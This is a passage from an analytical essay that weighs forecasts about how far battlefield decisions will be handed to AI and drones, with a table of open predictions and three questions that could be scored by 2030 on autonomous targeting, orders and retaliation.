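Skeptics have made mistakes in the other direction. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, many analysts expected air defences and jamming to limit cheap drones to a minor role in a war between large armies. Jamming did defeat many drones, as they predicted, but both armies responded by building drones in numbers few people had imagined. By Syrskyi's figure, drones became the main cause of equipment losses.

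In 2025 Vitaliy Goncharuk, a technology executive who had chaired Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that the direct effect of AI on the battlefield would "remain minimal for Ukraine". He had good evidence, because fibre-optic cable was then working better than AI targeting. About a year later, machine vision was in use at scale to lock on to targets that operators had chosen. Goncharuk could still defend the forecast because "minimal" is vague, but few people reading it in 2025 would have expected machine vision to be so widely used so soon.

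He was wrong about rung 1 of the ladder of delegated decisions, and the analysts were wrong about piloted drones, which aren't on the ladder. Neither mistake shows that skeptics are also too cautious about campaigns.

### Predictions that are still open

| Who | When | Claim | Due | Rung | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Milley, former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2024 | A quarter to a third of the US military will be robotic | 2034–39 | Not stated | Open |
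| Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief | Quoted in 2025 | People "fully or partially removed" from decisions to attack targets | "By 2027" | 2 or 3 | "Partially" is arguably true already |
| Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukraine's military intelligence | 2025 | Real combat robots | About 2035 | Not stated | Depends on "real" |
| Volodymyr Zelensky | 24 September 2025 | Drones will attack people and infrastructure with "no human involved" | "A matter of time, not much" | 2 | Reported in isolated cases |
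| Volodymyr Zelensky | 23 September 2026 | A real chance that AI will start making battlefield decisions | 2027 | Not stated | Arguably true already |
| Danylo Tsvok, head of Ukraine's Defense Artificial Intelligence Center | April 2026 | Smart weapons will work together under one assessment platform | 2029–31 | 3, perhaps 4 | Open |

Later coverage made Zelensky's 2026 warning about AI sound stronger than it was. Glavcom's *Зеленський заявив, що війну треба завершити до втручання штучного інтелекту* (2026) quotes him telling the UN there was a real chance that AI, and not only people, would start making decisions on the battlefield the following year. Two weeks later, RBC-Ukraine ran a headline asking whether war without people was a year away. At the end of October, NPR summarised the warning as AI possibly leading decisions on the battlefield. Starting to make some decisions is a much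 smaller claim than leading them, so a reader who saw only the later reports would be judging a prediction Zelensky had not made.

Zelensky's original prediction is almost impossible to prove wrong, because he spoke only of a real chance in 2027 and software choosing some targets would be enough to fulfil it. On the Ukrainian account of the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, software was already choosing some targets in July 2026, two months before the speech. An association of Ukrainian arms makers told RBC-Ukraine that Zelensky was describing a trend already under way, and that in most combat systems a commander or operator still makes the final decision to fire.

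Zelensky's 2025 prediction is also hard to test. *Ukraine’s Zelenskyy issues a stark warning about a global arms race* (Leff, 2025) quotes him as expecting drones to act with no human involved "except the few who control AI systems". Somebody would control the systems in almost any war, so the prediction would fit most outcomes.

Zaluzhnyi's "by 2027" could mean before 2027 begins or before it ends, and his "fully or partially" covers two very different claims. Partially removing a person from control could mean only that a drone steers itself through the last 500 metres, whereas a drone that picks which truck to attack has removed a person from that choice. If Zaluzhnyi meant that drones that choose their own targets would carry out most attacks, Ukraine and Russia would have to change over within about a year, faster than any programme in the first table managed. That seems unlikely, though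 it is possible because many drones already carry the cameras and computers they would need.

The Euromaidan Press article that quotes Zaluzhnyi also urges Ukraine to reach "swarm dominance by 2027", but it doesn't say what would count as dominance. If Ukraine could fly forty swarms a day and Russia thirty larger ones, both governments could say they were ahead.

Other predictions have no date. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *This is the First Robotics War* promises that every weapon system will have AI. The headline of Fuchs's (2026) Austrian newspaper article, *KI am Schlachtfeld*, says we are at the turning point. Ukraine aims to replace 30 percent of its frontline troops with machines, according to The Public's *The robot revolution*, which gives no deadline. That figure is close to Congress's third, Russia's 30 percent and Milley's quarter to a third. These are shares of different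 things, such as aircraft, combat power and soldiers, so their similarity suggests that people choose a fraction that sounds large but believable rather than calculate one.

### What the forecasters want

Nearly everyone who makes these predictions gains something if others believe them. Zelensky used his 2025 UN warning to ask for global rules on AI weapons and support in stopping Russia, and his 2026 warning to ask for peace before machines start making decisions. Zaluzhnyi argues that Ukraine must rely on technology because it lacks the people and money for a large war. The Israeli ministry made its prediction that every weapon will contain AI at a defence industry summit, where it could encourage purchases and investment. Russian officials in 2016 may have wanted to impress rivals as well as to fund laboratories.

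A speaker's interest in a prediction is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. The parts that don't serve that interest are more credible. Tsvok told the Associated Press (2026) that AI was a matter of Ukraine's survival, and his centre receives money from Britain's defence ministry, so he has every reason to promise a lot. He nevertheless said that the networked battlefield might take three to five years and that the aim was "not about reaching 100% autonomy".

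### Does anyone predict machine-run campaigns?

Tsvok comes nearest with his June 2026 prediction of a "war of operating systems" with Russia, again within three to five years, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*. AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) says AI systems would join into unified networks that speed up battlefield decisions. A network covering the whole front would be large enough to affect a campaign. But Tsvok does not say whether the network would only assign weapons to targets without approval (rung 3), or also hold drones back this week for an attack next week (rung 4).

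"On Hyperwar" went further in 2017 and described conflict with almost no human decisions, but it didn't say when this would happen. Bogosian held the opposite view, that automation up to the theatre level would not happen soon, which also had no date but has been right so far.

No prediction in either table concerns a machine that orders retaliation. Zelensky suggested in 2025 that drones could one day carry nuclear warheads, but a person could still give the order to launch them. Kott and Perconti excluded nuclear weapons and strategic questions, so their good result for military technology doesn't extend to rung 5. Past forecasts, including the missed targets for vehicles and aircraft, therefore provide almost no evidence about the upper rungs, and they don't show whether machine-run campaigns are near or far off.

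### Is the old record a poor guide after 2026?

General AI models improved so quickly in 2026 that older forecasts are a poor guide to what planning software will be able to do. Even before that, forecasts about computing were more accurate than most. Kott and Perconti cite a review of predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 percent of those on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Software may be able to draft a competent campaign plan before 2030, which would remove one reason for expecting people to keep running campaigns.

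The record of past predictions is a better guide to forecasts about fleets. Even with better software, navies have to pay for ships and factories have to build them, and the Pentagon's 2026 budget request for autonomous weapons stalled over how to fund it. Milley's forecast is of this kind, so the long history of missed forecasts of how much of a force would be autonomous should count heavily against it. AI could speed up design and production, but it would not resolve funding disputes in Congress.

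The authority given to software follows neither pattern. The ban on Patriot's automatic mode lasted until 1991, when Scud missiles came too fast for its crews. To predict that in 1989, a forecaster would have needed to foresee a war with Iraq, and the progress of computers and the army's budget would have been little help. Predicting whether a headquarters will let software issue orders likewise partly requires predicting wars, accidents and how desperate a commander becomes.

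Better software still matters because it removes one reason to keep a person in control. A general who runs a campaign because the program plans badly may hand it over once the program plans well. Better planning does not answer the objection that a person should be accountable for the decision.

### Questions that could be scored by 2030

A forecast that gives a probability can be scored for accuracy. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose one analyst gives Zelensky's event a 10 percent chance and another gives it 90 percent. If both just called it "a real chance", as they might, readers couldn't tell their forecasts apart. With the probabilities stated, the first analyst scores 0.81 and the second 0.01 if the event happens.

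The event also needs a definition that two people with opposite views would apply in the same way. These three questions cover rungs 2, 4 and 5:

1. Before 1 January 2030, will a government or a United Nations investigation state publicly that one country's weapons made at least 1,000 attacks on ground targets within 12 months in which software chose the particular target and no person approved it? Attacks on a target that a person marked beforehand do not count.
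2. Before 1 January 2030, will a government, a legislature's auditors or an official inquiry state publicly that software issued orders to a force of at least 1,000 people or 100 uncrewed vehicles, for at least 72 hours of combat, without a person approving the orders before they went out? Exercises and air defence do not count.
3. Before 1 January 2030, will a government publish a law, doctrine or order that lets software launch a counter-strike on another country's territory, nuclear or conventional, without a person's approval after the attack that triggers it?

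For the second question, a program that sends its orders unless an officer objects within ten minutes counts as a yes, because nobody has to approve them. If a general approves three days of orders after a glance, the answer is no. The question tests only for approval because outsiders can establish whether somebody approved an order much more easily than whether they thought about it, though people who think such approval is meaningless will object.

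The third question covers a system whose responses a president chose in peacetime, such as the one Lowther and McGiffin proposed for the United States, because nobody would approve the strike once the attack had begun. It doesn't cover an order for officers to retaliate automatically, such as the one in North Korea's 2022 nuclear law, unless the order also allows software to carry out the strike.

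Answering any of the three questions depends on governments or investigators making the facts public. A yes would be strong evidence that authority had moved, but a no would be weaker evidence that it had not, particularly for the third question, because a government that had built such a system might keep it secret, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter.
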